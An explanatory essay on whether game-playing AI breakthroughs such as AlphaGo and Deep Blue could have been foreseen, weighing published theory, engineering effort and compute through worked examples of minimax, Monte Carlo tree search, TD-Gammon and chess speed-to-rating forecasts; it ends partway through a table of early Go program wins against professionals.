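# Were breakthroughs combining deep learning and tree search foreseeable? The parts played by theory, engineering and compute

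## The question, and what neural networks and tree search are

AlphaGo is a computer program that plays the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, built it by combining tree search with deep neural networks. Tree search chooses a move by examining possible moves, the possible replies to each, and so on. A deep neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a great many numerical weights, arranged in layers and adjusted during training. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one.

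Specialists said both that AlphaGo had come early and that it contained little that was new, two claims that are hard to reconcile. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), DeepMind's own account of the program, called a win over a professional a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". Ten years later, in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), DeepMind's head, Hassabis, still put the win a decade before many experts thought it possible. But in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*, the neuroscientist Christof Koch found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in AlphaGo's algorithms and gave the credit to "superb software engineering" on fairly standard hardware. *AlphaGo and AI Fears* (Conn, 2016) reported that most AI researchers would have put such a win about a decade off,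 and also that none of the methods stood out as new, a view that the AI researcher Stuart Russell shared.

Both opinions are weaker than they sound. DeepMind had an interest in appearing early, and Conn had talked to a few people rather than conducting a survey. Silver and colleagues did claim a new search algorithm and a novel way of combining two kinds of training. Bart Selman, another AI researcher, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that AlphaGo was the first clear hybrid of deep learning with a search algorithm. Quanta Magazine (2016) described the new element as a way of "bottling" something like a player's intuitive sense of position. Much of this disagreement is about whether a new combination of old parts counts as new. Still, if the parts were old, someone who knew them well might have foreseen the result. The question here is whether specialists could have done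 so from theory already in print, and how far engineering effort and hardware determined when it happened.

### A game tree worked by hand

Suppose you can play Left or Right, and your opponent has two possible replies to each move. After each reply, you have some chance of winning.

| Your move | Opponent's reply | Your chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Left | L1 | 0.9 |
| Left | L2 | 0.3 |
| Right | R1 | 0.6 |
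| Right | R2 | 0.5 |

Left leads to the best position in the table, but a competent opponent will answer it with L2, so Left is worth 0.3. The opponent's best answer to Right is R2, so Right is worth 0.5 and is the better move. This procedure is called minimax. It takes the lowest value over the opponent's replies and the highest over your own moves. Conn dates the idea of using it for chess to 1913.

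With two moves to choose from and two turns to look ahead, the tree has 2² = 4 end points. A game that lasts d turns, with b legal moves per turn, has about b^d possible sequences of moves. Silver and colleagues give b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go, so chess has roughly 10^123 sequences and Go roughly 10^360. No computer can search either tree in full, so a program has to examine only part of it.

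The program can cut the depth of the search by stopping after a few moves, instead of playing every line to the end, and giving the position it has reached a numerical value, as in the last column of the table. This method, called position evaluation, had already made programs better than the best humans at chess, checkers and Othello, but researchers believed it was intractable in Go. The program can also cut the breadth by looking only at moves that seem worth considering.

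Another way to get the numbers is to play the position out many times, quickly and partly at random, and count the wins. Each simulated game is called a rollout. Plain averaging can mislead, as the small tree shows. If the rollouts try the opponent's replies equally often, Left averages (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.6 and Right (0.6 + 0.5)/2 = 0.55, so the program wrongly picks Left. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) addresses this by keeping statistics at every branch and sending more simulations down the replies that have worked best for the player whose turn it is. If a share p of the simulations on each side goes to the opponent's stronger reply, Left averages 0.9 − 0.6p and Right 0.6 − 0.1p. Right leads once p passes 0.6, so the search finds the better move only if it runs long enough. MCTS was well known by the time of AlphaGo. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI*, the Microsoft researcher Langford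 remarked that people had known for a decade how unusually effective it was in Go.

### Networks that learn from games

A neural network can supply knowledge that the search lacks. A value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position, and a policy network gives each legal move there a probability of being worth considering. Both learn from examples instead of having a programmer write the knowledge in. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the examples, usually by gradient descent, which compares the output with the right answer and moves each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

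One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the estimate be v = w × x, where x is some measured feature of the position and w is the weight. For position R2 take x = 0.5 and w = 1, so v = 0.5. The game goes on and you win, which counts as z = 1. The update is

change in w = step size × (z − v) × (slope of v with respect to w).

The slope is x, so with a step size of 0.1 the weight rises by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, to 1.025, and the next estimate for the same position is 0.5125. A loss would have lowered the weight by the same amount. Over many games, the increases and decreases balance when the estimate matches the true frequency of wins. Silver and colleagues used a rule of this form to train AlphaGo's value network, a deep network with many weights.

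Learning from examples requires someone to supply the right answers. Reinforcement learning uses only a reward, which in Go is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of the game. After each game, the training rule makes every move the program chose slightly more probable if it won and slightly less probable if it lost. Suppose a policy network starts by choosing Left and Right equally often against an opponent who replies well. In a hundred games with Left it wins about 30 and loses 70, a net reward of −40, while with Right it breaks even. The weights drift toward Right without anyone labelling it as correct. Bad moves in a won game get the same push as good ones, and it takes a great many games to average that out. The program can generate these games through self-play, playing against itself or earlier versions of itself, which requires only computer time.

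### Measuring strength

To say whether a program arrived early one needs a scale of strength. The usual one is the Elo rating, named after the physicist who devised it for chess. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1 and a draw one half. Silver and colleagues mention a gap of 230 points, roughly one amateur rank on the Go server they used. Here 10^(−230/400) is about 0.27, and 1/1.27 is about 0.79, so the stronger player should score 79%. The formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a number from one pool of players means nothing in another pool unless the two have met.

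### Four things a forecaster might foresee

A result can be foreseeable in at least four respects: whether it will come, by what method, when, and from whom. People who foresaw AlphaGo in one of these respects missed it in others. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn that people in her field had long looked forward to a program that could master Go, but were surprised that it came "so soon". Conn also reports a common belief that a Go program would have to break the board into parts and recombine them, as human players do. Most experts thought this would need a new technique, but AlphaGo did not work this way. To predict who would build it, a forecaster would have had to guess that Google would buy a small London company and that the company would put about twenty people on a board game.

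On this reading, the two opinions of 2016 are compatible, because "little that was new" refers to AlphaGo's ingredients and "a decade early" refers to its date. But the first opinion is easier to reach in hindsight. Once AlphaGo existed, anyone could trace its parts back through the literature. Beforehand, the same literature contained many other parts and many ways to combine them, most of which would presumably have failed.

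Three causes recur in the cases that follow. *Known theory* means methods and mathematical results published before a project began. *Engineering* is the work of combining, tuning, parallelising and feeding data to known methods until they perform. *Compute* is the amount of calculation used, either to build the system (training compute) or to produce each move or answer (test-time compute). AlphaGo's engineering included a search that ran simulations on ordinary processors while graphics processors evaluated its networks in parallel, because evaluating the networks took several orders of magnitude more calculation than applying older rules of thumb. As for compute, the single-machine version used 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors, and the distributed version used 1,202 and 176.

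Anyone can read published theory, but chips and the people who know how to use them cost money. Engineering and compute therefore tend to increase together when a rich company takes an interest, and it can be hard to tell afterwards which of them was responsible for a breakthrough.

### What the theorems promise and what they leave out

Two bodies of mathematics bear directly on programs like AlphaGo, and both predate it.

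The universal approximation theorems concern what a neural network can represent. Hornik (1991) proved one for networks whose units have a continuous, bounded and nonconstant response. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε > 0, some network N satisfies |f(x) − N(x)| < ε at every point x of the set, "provided that sufficiently many hidden units are available" (hidden units are those between input and output). Perfect play gives every Go position a definite value, so there is a network that evaluates Go positions almost perfectly.

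The theorem guarantees less than it seems to, since a printed table with one entry per position could also represent the function, though by Hassabis's count it would need 10^170 entries. Fleuret's lecture notes, *Multi-Layer Perceptrons*, point out that the theorem doesn't relate the accuracy you want to the size of network you need, and that it covers only the error on the training data, not on new cases. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that gradient descent will find the right weights. Hutter's *Universality of Neural Networks* fairly describes the ability to represent a function as a necessary precondition for learning it.

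Silver and colleagues at DeepMind ran into one of these gaps when they first trained the value network on complete human games. The network memorised outcomes instead of learning to judge positions, and its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on games it had not seen. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network could predict the result by recognising the game. When the team instead trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, the errors were 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on unseen ones. A forecaster could not have learned from any approximation theorem that this problem would arise, or how long it would take to fix.

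For tree search, the corresponding results are convergence theorems. Kocsis and Szepesvári's *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning* introduced UCT in 2006, a form of MCTS that adds a bonus to each move's average, with larger bonuses for moves tried less often. It proved that UCT's chance of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations t goes to infinity. The bound on that chance is proportional to (1/t) raised to the power (ρ/2)(Δ/36)², where Δ is the gap in value between the best move and the next best, and ρ is an unspecified positive constant. In the small tree above, the gap is 0.2, so (Δ/36)² is 1/32,400. Even if ρ/2 were as large as 1, halving the bound would take 2^32,400 times as many simulations. In practice, a search settles a four-ended tree almost at once, so the bound is no use for estimating how many simulations a search needs.

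Their experiments were more encouraging. On random artificial game trees, UCT found the right move after about b^(d/2) simulations, the square root of the tree's size. For Go that is still about 10^180 simulations, so AlphaGo cannot have won by approaching the limit at which perfect play is guaranteed. It won by playing better than its opponents, and the convergence theorem does not cover how strong imperfect play is.

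UCT can do far worse than this in the worst case. Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, showed that it converges but that the phase before convergence "may last very long". Orseau and Munos (2024), in *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants*, corrected the proof and extended it to the selection rule in AlphaGo. Their example is a chain of 20 decisions, at each of which the program can leave with a reward or go on. Leaving at once gives a reward of 0.95, leaving one step later gives 0.90, and so on down to nothing, but going on all 20 times gives 1. The search's early samples all favour leaving. For most of the chain, the number of visits each step requires grows roughly as the square of the number required at the step below it, and the squaring compounds. If the policy network rates both options equally, their formula gives a minimum of 2^256 simulations,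 about 10^77, before the program first finds the best path. (The paper prints 10^200, which seems to come from using natural logarithms where the formula has base 2.) Trying every path in a two-way tree of that depth would take about a million simulations.

Go is evidently not like that chain, but theory could not show this in advance. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (2012) notes that such worst-case results "do not explain the success of UCT in practice" in games such as Go, where a program has time for only a limited number of simulations. Theory still does not explain that success. In *On the Convergence Rate of MCTS for the Optimal Value Estimation*, Chang (2024) cites a proof that the error of a suitably modified UCT shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many simulations.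 He calls this rate dispiriting compared with the method's practical record, and says that UCT-based search still lacks theoretical support except as a heuristic.

By 2007, a specialist could have known of a proof that a suitable network exists, a proof that the search converges, and a warning that convergence might take longer than the age of the universe. These results were as consistent with a win over a professional in 2010 as with one in 2040. To judge which date was more likely, the specialist would have needed measurements of how much stronger existing programs became with each doubling of compute, how fast compute was getting cheaper, and how many people were working on the problem.

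## Backgammon and chess in the 1990s

By the late 1970s, chess programmers knew roughly how many rating points a faster machine would gain them. The builders of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used this estimate to work out how fast their machine had to be. Backgammon programmers had no similar estimate. A few years before Deep Blue's win, a neural network played backgammon nearly as well as the best humans, and its strength surprised the man who built it.

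### TD-Gammon

In backgammon, two players move checkers in opposite directions along a track, as the dice allow, and can send back a lone enemy checker by landing on it. The dice make deep search impractical. In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (1995), Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, counts 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal ways to play each, so every turn multiplies the number of positions to search by several hundred, far more than in chess. A backgammon program can therefore look only a move or two ahead and has to be good at judging the positions it reaches. Tesauro had already trained a network called Neurogammon on recorded expert games. It won the 1989 Computer Olympiad, but he rated its play as only strong intermediate.

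For his next program, TD-Gammon, he used self-play and temporal-difference learning, a method that Tech Monitor credits to Richard Sutton of GTE Laboratories. Temporal-difference learning compares each estimate of a game's result with the next estimate, made one move later, when less of the game is left to predict. AlphaGo's value network was instead trained by comparing each estimate with the actual result.

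In a training game, the program rolls the dice, scores every position it can legally reach, and plays the move that scores best for the side to move. After each move it adjusts every weight w by

change in w = α × (Y_{t+1} − Y_t) × Σ λ^(t−k) × (slope of Y_k with respect to w),

where the sum runs over all positions k from the start of the game to the current one, t. Y_t is the estimate for position t and α is a small step size. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far back each correction reaches. At the end of the game, the actual result takes the place of Y_{t+1}.

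The one-weight network v = w × x can serve as an example again, with w = 1, α = 0.1 and λ = 0.5. Suppose a game has three positions, x = 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and ends in a win. The estimate rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so the weight goes up by 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005. The estimate then falls to 0.4, so the weight goes down by 0.1 × 0.2 × (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.017. The win adds 0.1 × 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.0495. The total change is +0.0375, ignoring the slight shifts in the estimates as w changes. With λ = 1, the corrections add up to the change given by the earlier rule. With a smaller λ, the program relies more on its own later estimates.

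The network's weights started out random, and its first games often lasted hundreds or thousands of moves, compared with 50 or 60 in normal play. Within a few thousand games, it had learned to hit enemy checkers and protect its own. Tesauro's best network without built-in backgammon knowledge had 40 hidden units and, after 200,000 games, played about as well as Neurogammon. To improve play further, he added the hand-designed features he had used in Neurogammon, so the versions that challenged the experts did not learn entirely "from scratch", to use Tech Monitor's phrase. According to *The Neural Network That Mastered Backgammon*, a short web history, version 2.1 had played 1.5 million games against itself by 1993.

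| Version | Look-ahead | Opponents | Games | Net points | Points per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1991) | 1 ply | Robertie, Magriel, Davis | 51 | −13 | −0.25 |
| 2.0 (1992) | 2 plies | Several top players | 38 | −7 | −0.18 |
| 2.1 | 2 plies | Robertie | 40 | −1 | −0.03 |

Because backgammon involves dice, forty games are too few to show whether TD-Gammon was slightly better or slightly worse than its opponent, so the opinions of experts who studied its play are probably better evidence. Bill Robertie, a former world champion, estimated that version 2.1 was within a few hundredths of a point per game of the best human players. Kit Woolsey, one of the ten highest-rated players in the world, thought its positional judgement was far better than his own, but he found mistakes in positions that a human could simply calculate. For thirty years, nearly all top players had played the opening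 rolls 2-1, 4-1 and 5-1 in one way, and after TD-Gammon's analysis nearly all of them switched to another.

A specialist probably could not have foreseen how well TD-Gammon would play. Sutton's temporal-difference method was in print, and Tesauro cites the universal approximation theorem, but he also says the program's strength was "well beyond what one could have expected" from earlier theory and experiments in reinforcement learning. He had set out to explore the method and compare it with training on expert games. He used an ordinary IBM workstation, so hardware trends would not have been much help in predicting the result either.

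### Why the recipe stayed with backgammon

Tesauro attributed much of TD-Gammon's success to the dice. They force a self-playing program into varied positions. In a game without chance, the program may keep visiting the same narrow set of positions and settle on a terrible strategy that happens to work against itself, as researchers had already seen in checkers and Go. The dice also help random games end, since backgammon pieces mostly move forward. A chess program playing at random might shuffle its pieces forever and never receive a reward.

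His other point is that the values a network has to learn vary more smoothly in backgammon than in chess. In backgammon, moving one checker usually changes the chance of winning only a little. In chess, the true value of a position is a win, a draw or a loss, and moving one pawn can change it from one to another. TD-Gammon's estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, which would have been too much for master play if the errors were independent. But the positions a player chooses between look alike, so the network misjudged them all by about the same amount and still ranked them correctly. This cancellation is less reliable where similar positions can have very different values.

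Tesauro left open the possibility that self-play would work beyond backgammon, and he reported encouraging early results from Sebastian Thrun in chess and from Schraudolph and colleagues in Go. But Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov two years later, used a hand-built evaluation function, and ten years after that the best Go programs still could not beat good human players.

In 1995, a specialist could reasonably have taken TD-Gammon either as evidence that networks can acquire judgement by playing themselves or as a peculiarity of dice games. AlphaGo's value network later learned from self-play in Go, and its successor AlphaZero learned chess in the same way, so dice had helped but were not necessary. The 30 million games used to train AlphaGo's value network were about twenty times as many as TD-Gammon had played, and each required far more computation.

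### Deep Blue and the value of a ply

Deep Blue did nearly the reverse of TD-Gammon, searching an enormous number of positions and evaluating each one crudely. Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed its chips, wrote in *Cracking Go* (IEEE Spectrum, 2007) that it probably evaluated a single position no better than a middling amateur would.

The search used alpha-beta pruning, which gives the same answer as minimax but skips moves that cannot affect the choice. In the small tree worked by hand earlier, suppose the program first finds that Right is worth 0.5, then examines the reply L2 to Left, which leaves a 0.3 chance of winning. It can skip L1, because Left is now worth at most 0.3. If it had examined L1 first, with its 0.9, it would have needed to examine L2 as well, so the saving depends on trying strong replies early. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues estimated in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990)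 that with this pruning each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 6 instead of 38. A 12-ply search then examines about 3 billion positions (38⁶) instead of about 10¹⁹ (38¹²).

Stopping every line at the same depth can mislead a chess program, because the last move may be the first half of an exchange. Programs therefore follow captures until the position is quiet. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, cites an early measurement in which this helped as much as searching four plies deeper. Following captures usually requires searching only two to four times as many positions, whereas four more full plies would require up to a thousand times as many.

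Deep Blue had 480 custom chips, each able to search 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they sustained about 200 million, a fifth of their theoretical peak. The machine searched about 12 plies ahead in all lines and up to about 40 in forcing ones. The evaluation function was built into the chips and covered features such as king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, with weights that the team could change between games. For an earlier machine, Deep Thought, the team had fitted about 120 weights automatically to 900 master games, but the result was no better than the hand-tuned evaluations of other academic programs.

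Nearly all of this theory was old. Claude Shannon had outlined the basic design in 1949, and alpha-beta pruning followed several years later. The team even left out null-move pruning, a useful published technique that one of its own members, Murray Campbell, had helped to invent. It lets the opponent move twice in a row and abandons the line if the position is still good for the side that passed. Hsu later wrote that applying it repeatedly appears to reduce the growth of the search per ply to about the fourth root of the number of moves, which for 38 moves is about 2.5.

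### From a hardware trend to a date

A measurement by Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories made Deep Blue predictable. He had his chess machine, Belle, play against itself at different search depths and found that each extra ply added about 200 rating points. Hsu's 2007 article gives 200 to 300. Searching one ply deeper requires six times the speed, or about 2.6 doublings, so each doubling added roughly 77 to 116 points.

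Hsu, Campbell and Hoane (1995), in *Deep Blue System Overview*, applied this to Kasparov. Deep Thought searched about 700,000 positions a second and had a rating about 350 points below his when it lost to him in 1989. They added 200 points because he had studied the machine's games, which made the gap 550, and they treated that as three plies:

700,000 × 6³ ≈ 151 million positions a second.

Deep Blue won two years later, searching 200 million positions a second. The agreement slightly overstates the estimate's accuracy, because the experimental version that played Kasparov in 1989 could search over two million positions a second. Starting from that speed, the estimated requirement would have been above 400 million.

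Deep Thought 2, an interim machine, provided a check on the rule. It searched 3 to 5 million positions a second, about one ply deeper than its predecessor, so by the rule, it should have been 150 rating points behind Kasparov. Hsu and colleagues estimated that it was about 200 points behind, although its software had also improved by then.

To predict a date, a forecaster also needs to know how fast search speed is growing. Hitech, a leading machine in 1985, searched 120,000 positions a second, and by August 1988 Deep Thought searched 750,000, which means speed doubled about every 14 months. The table extends this rate from 1988, along with a slower doubling time of 18 months, which people often associate with Moore's law (the regular growth in the number of transistors on a chip).

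| Plies needed to close 550 points | Speed needed (positions a second) | Year, doubling every 14 months | Year, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (275 points each) | 25 million | 1994 | 1996 |
| 3 (183 points each) | 151 million | 1997 | 2000 |
| 4 (138 points each) | 907 million | 2000 | 2004 |

A forecaster in 1989 could have defended any of these six dates, and 1997 stands out only in hindsight. Still, a ten-year window is much narrower than any that could be derived from the convergence theorems.

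People close to the project expected the machine to beat the world champion sooner than it did. Hsu and colleagues wrote in 1990 that a machine searching a billion positions a second would play its first game in 1992, and that the speed alone "might well" make it stronger than Kasparov. COMPUTE! (1990) reported a prediction by Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery that a computer would be champion within four years. They were wrong mostly about how long the engineering would take. Hsu had designed the chip for Deep Thought in about six months, but the chip for the new machine took more than three years.

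Thompson's data was misleading beyond 8 plies. At those depths, Belle gained markedly less from searching further, which suggested that faster machines would stop improving well short of Kasparov's level. The faster machines that followed did not show this effect. Hsu and colleagues could only guess at the reason. One possibility was that Belle's design did not suit deeper searches.

Speed alone was also not quite enough. In their first match, in 1996, Deep Blue was level with Kasparov after four games, before he found its weaknesses and won the last two. For the rematch, the team put chess knowledge ahead of speed, so they revised the chip and skipped software work that could have made the machine two to four times faster. Deep Blue won the rematch 3½ to 2½, which Hsu converts to a rating of about 2875, though he warns that six games is a very small sample. If Kasparov had won the last game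 instead of losing it, the same formula would have given about 2760.

In 1957, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI and later a Nobel laureate in economics, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1966, programs still played like beginners. Simon could not have used Thompson's rule, which came two decades later and applied to a different kind of program. Hsu recalls that until the late 1970s most researchers wanted programs to imitate human thinking and examine only the moves a person would find meaningful. This approach made little progress, so there was no steady trend to extend. Professional players could also underestimate computers. In January 1988, Kasparov answered "No way" when asked whether a computer would defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and Deep Thought did so ten months later.

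### How smooth the ratings were

Ordinary chess programs improved steadily, although Deep Blue's win looked sudden. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has rated programs since 1984 by playing them against each other on standard computers. For *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts compared the best ratings at the end of each year and measured jumps in years of normal progress. It found no jump as large as ten years between 1984 and 2018. The biggest, in 2008, was equal to four years. Katja Grace worked out that part of it came from the association's move to faster test computers at about the time that a strong new program appeared.

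The list leaves out the custom machines, so it can give only a rough idea of whether Deep Blue was ahead of its time. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) found that the top program on the list first passed the highest human rating in 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902. That would mean IBM's special hardware reached the champion's level nine years before standard computers did, though this comparison is loose because the program ratings come mainly from games between programs.

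The same page gives a sense of how ambitious Simon's ten-year prediction was. Its best guess, based on a diagram without sources, is that the strongest program of 1957 had a rating of about 800. By 2006 the top program was rated 2902, an average gain of 43 points a year. Simon's prediction would have required a gain of about 200 points a year.

### Modern programs on old computers

If playing at Kasparov's level required searching 200 million positions a second, hardware largely determined when computers reached it. But if better software could have reached that level with far fewer, the lack of such software also delayed them. One way to find out is to run a modern program at the speed of an old computer.

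*measuring hardware overhang*, an online post from August 2020, estimated how well Stockfish 8, once among the strongest classical chess programs, would have played on older hardware. The test used a modern computer but limited the number of positions Stockfish could search, and ran 10,000 matches against slower copies of itself and older programs. It then used published benchmarks to convert positions into MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and MIPS into the year when a typical processor reached that speed. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at 68 MIPS. Intel's 100 MHz 486-DX4, a desktop chip from 1994, ran at 70 MIPS. A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, put Stockfish's rating at about 3,000 on a Pentium II from 1997. The overall estimate was that modern software is worth about ten years, or a factor of 100 to 1,000 in compute.

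The difference from Deep Blue is larger still. The benchmarks in the post imply that Stockfish at 68 MIPS searches between 1,400 and 3,200 positions a second, so Deep Blue searched roughly 60,000 to 150,000 times as many. The two systems counted and examined positions differently, but differences in counting are unlikely to explain most of that gap. On this evidence, a desktop computer could have played at Kasparov's level by about 1994, and a faster machine could have done so some years earlier.

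The test did not use a 486, and it gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on such a machine. Old processors also search fewer positions per second for each MIPS, about 20 on a Pentium-150 against 47 on a recent AMD chip (the post prints these two figures the wrong way round). Correcting for this moves the date about 18 months later, and correcting for the memory adds perhaps a year. Together, these corrections could move the date from 1994 to about 1997, though still on a desktop computer. The year matched to each processor is also uncertain by up to two years. The ratings are a more awkward problem, since the 2850 comes from a chain of games between programs, while Kasparov earned his rating against people.

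Some independent support comes from a 2020 forum discussion, *what is the oldest hardware when engines at GM level?* Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the chess program Komodo, estimated that the best programs would be a fair match for strong grandmasters in rapid games with only 15 milliseconds a move on one thread of a fairly fast computer. Tournament play allows three minutes a move, so a computer 12,000 times slower could do the same amount of searching. This is one expert's judgement, and he excluded the very top players.

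The reverse test would run a program from the 1990s on a modern computer. It might not give the same answer, because programmers design software for the machines they have, and an old program may make poor use of a thousandfold increase in speed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes a search through a large rating list, headed by Stockfish 14 at 3745, that found no ratings for old programs on modern hardware. The list includes Fritz 5.32, from 1997, but its rating comes from a Pentium 90.

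The most serious objection to the experiment is that nobody could have written Stockfish 8 in 1994. A reader of the 2020 post described the progress since Deep Blue as a collection of fairly small tricks specific to chess, such as better opening libraries and finer tuning. Finding such tricks also takes computing power. An improvement of 5 rating points raises the expected score from 50% to 50.7%, and if half the games are draws, it takes roughly 10,000 games to distinguish that gain from luck. Deep Blue's team played 40 test games against commercial programs. The same test would take a thousand times as long on a computer a thousand times slower, so part of the improvement that the experiment attributes to software depended on later hardware.

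This problem is worse for neural networks. The post also reports testing Leela Chess Zero, which combines a neural network with tree search, and estimates that it would reach a rating of about 3,000 on a Pentium 200, a chip from the mid-1990s. That estimate covers only the compute needed to run the network, and training it had taken orders of magnitude more.

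## Go programs before AlphaGo

Searching deeper made chess programs stronger because even a crude evaluation, such as adding up the pieces, is roughly right in chess. Go programmers had no comparable evaluation, and this was a bigger obstacle than the size of the search tree, even though Go has about 250 legal moves a turn. Rémi Coulom pointed out in his 2006 paper *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Go on a small 9×9 board has fewer legal positions than chess and about as many moves per turn. Chess methods still could not produce a 9×9 program that beat experienced players.

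A Go position is hard to evaluate because a single stone is worth little. The result depends on which groups of stones will eventually be captured and how much territory each side will surround, and a stone placed early can affect it hundreds of moves later. Chess programs can search until they reach a quiet position and evaluate that, but most Go positions are unsettled even when neither side can capture anything. According to *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go*, a 2012 review by a group that included the inventors of UCT, the best known evaluation functions judged positions at the level of a beginner.

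Before 2006, the strongest programs ranked at about 6 kyu on KGS, a server where people and programs play ranked games. Amateur ranks rise from 30 kyu, for beginners, to 1 kyu, and then from 1 dan to 7 dan. One rank is worth one handicap stone, which the weaker player puts on the board before the game. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. In the 1990s the Ing Foundation offered prizes to programs that could beat trainee professionals, most of them in their early teens. Programs won with 17 handicap stones in 1991 and with 11 in 1997, but never with nine. These results may overstate the programs' strength, because a person who knew a program's habits could do much better. In 1998 Martin Müller, an amateur 5 dan, gave the program The Many Faces of Go 29 stones and won, according to computer-go.info, which lists games between people and Go programs.

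### Monte Carlo tree search

Coulom's program, Crazy Stone, did without an evaluation function and relied on rollouts. Monte Carlo tree search repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Descent.** Start from the position on the board and go down the tree built so far, choosing the move with the best score at each position.
2. **Rollout.** On leaving the tree, play quick, partly random moves for both sides until the game ends.
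3. **Update.** Add the result to the counts of games and wins at every position passed on the way down.
4. **Growth.** Add the first new position of the rollout to the tree.

The program then usually plays the move with the most wins, not the one with the highest win percentage. *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, an IEEE Spectrum article by the developers of the Go program Fuego, explains that a move that won 65,000 of 100,000 simulations is a safer choice than one that won 7 of 10.

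The best-known score for the descent is the UCT rule, which Kocsis and Szepesvári took from the mathematics of slot machines, where a gambler has to choose between a machine that has paid well so far and others he has hardly tried. For each move,

score = w/n + c × √(ln N / n),

where n is the number of simulations of that move, w is the number of those that the side to move won, and N is the number of simulations of all moves from the position. The constant c sets the size of the bonus, which is the second term. The table applies the rule, with c = 1, to three moves whose counts come from Coulom's slides, *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*.

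| Move | Wins / simulations | Win rate | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9/15 | 0.600 | 0.476 | 1.076 |
| B | 3/9 | 0.333 | 0.615 | 0.948 |
| C | 2/6 | 0.333 | 0.753 | 1.086 |

The program simulates C next because it has tried C only six times, even though A has won far more often. If that simulation is a loss, C's score drops to 0.986 and the program goes back to A. With c = 0.5, it would have chosen A straight away.

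The proof that UCT converges depends on this bonus, since without it a few unlucky simulations could make the program permanently stop trying the best move. But the developers of MoGo, a French program that soon overtook Crazy Stone on the full board, found that it played best with no bonus (c = 0), a setting the proof doesn't cover. MoGo also used a method called rapid action value estimation (RAVE). In Go, a move is often about as good now as it would be a few turns later, so RAVE also counted simulations in which MoGo played the move at any later point. This gave the program a rough estimate of every move's value without a bonus for exploring.

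Theory did not help much with the rollouts either. MoGo's developers restricted them to moves that matched small, hand-picked patterns of stones. A more skilful rollout policy can weaken the whole program, because if it leaves too little to chance, every rollout repeats the same mistakes. Developers had to find the right balance of skill and randomness by trial and error.

### Whether random rollouts were foreseeable

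The idea of judging positions by random play predates 2006. Bruce Abramson proposed it for games without chance in 1990, and Bernd Brügmann wrote a Go program based on it in 1993. In his slides *The Monte-Carlo Revolution in Go* (2009), Coulom recalls that Brügmann's program was "not taken seriously". A group in Paris returned to the idea around 2000. Coulom described his tree search as similar to one that Chang, Fu and Marcus had published for general planning problems. His main improvement was a better way of combining simulation results.

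Slow computers were probably one reason for the delay. By Coulom's figures, estimating a move's win rate to within 0.01 takes about 10,000 rollouts, and his program played about 5,000 a second on the full board. Comparing 250 moves this way, without a tree, would take more than eight minutes. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, a 1993 machine would have managed about three rollouts a second and needed nine days. A smaller board or a rougher estimate would have cut that time greatly, but Brügmann could not have tested the idea properly on the full board.

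The method also looked absurd because it judges a position by how two incompetent players would do if they continued the game from there. In 2000, a specialist could have found Monte Carlo Go in the literature, alongside many approaches that seemed more promising.

On the 9×9 board, Crazy Stone won 25% of its games against GNU Go, a traditional program, when it had 4 minutes a game, 32% with 8 minutes and 36% with 16. Quadrupling the time gained it about 90 rating points, but with only 100 games at each setting, the margin of error is as large as the gain. Even Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, underestimated how well tree search would work on the full 19×19 board. He wrote that searching everything in one tree "does not seem reasonable" there, but MoGo won a 19×19 tournament with that approach a year later.

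### From nine handicap stones to four

Programs first caught up with professionals on the 9×9 board, where Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, a 9 dan professional, in an even game in 2009. On the full board they still needed a handicap. The table lists some of their wins against professionals, taken from computer-go.info.

| Date | Program | Opponent | Handicap | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Kim, 8 dan | 9 stones | 3,200 |
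| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Aoba, 4 dan | 7 stones | 8 |
| February 2009 | MoGo | Chien, 1 dan | 6 stones | 640 |
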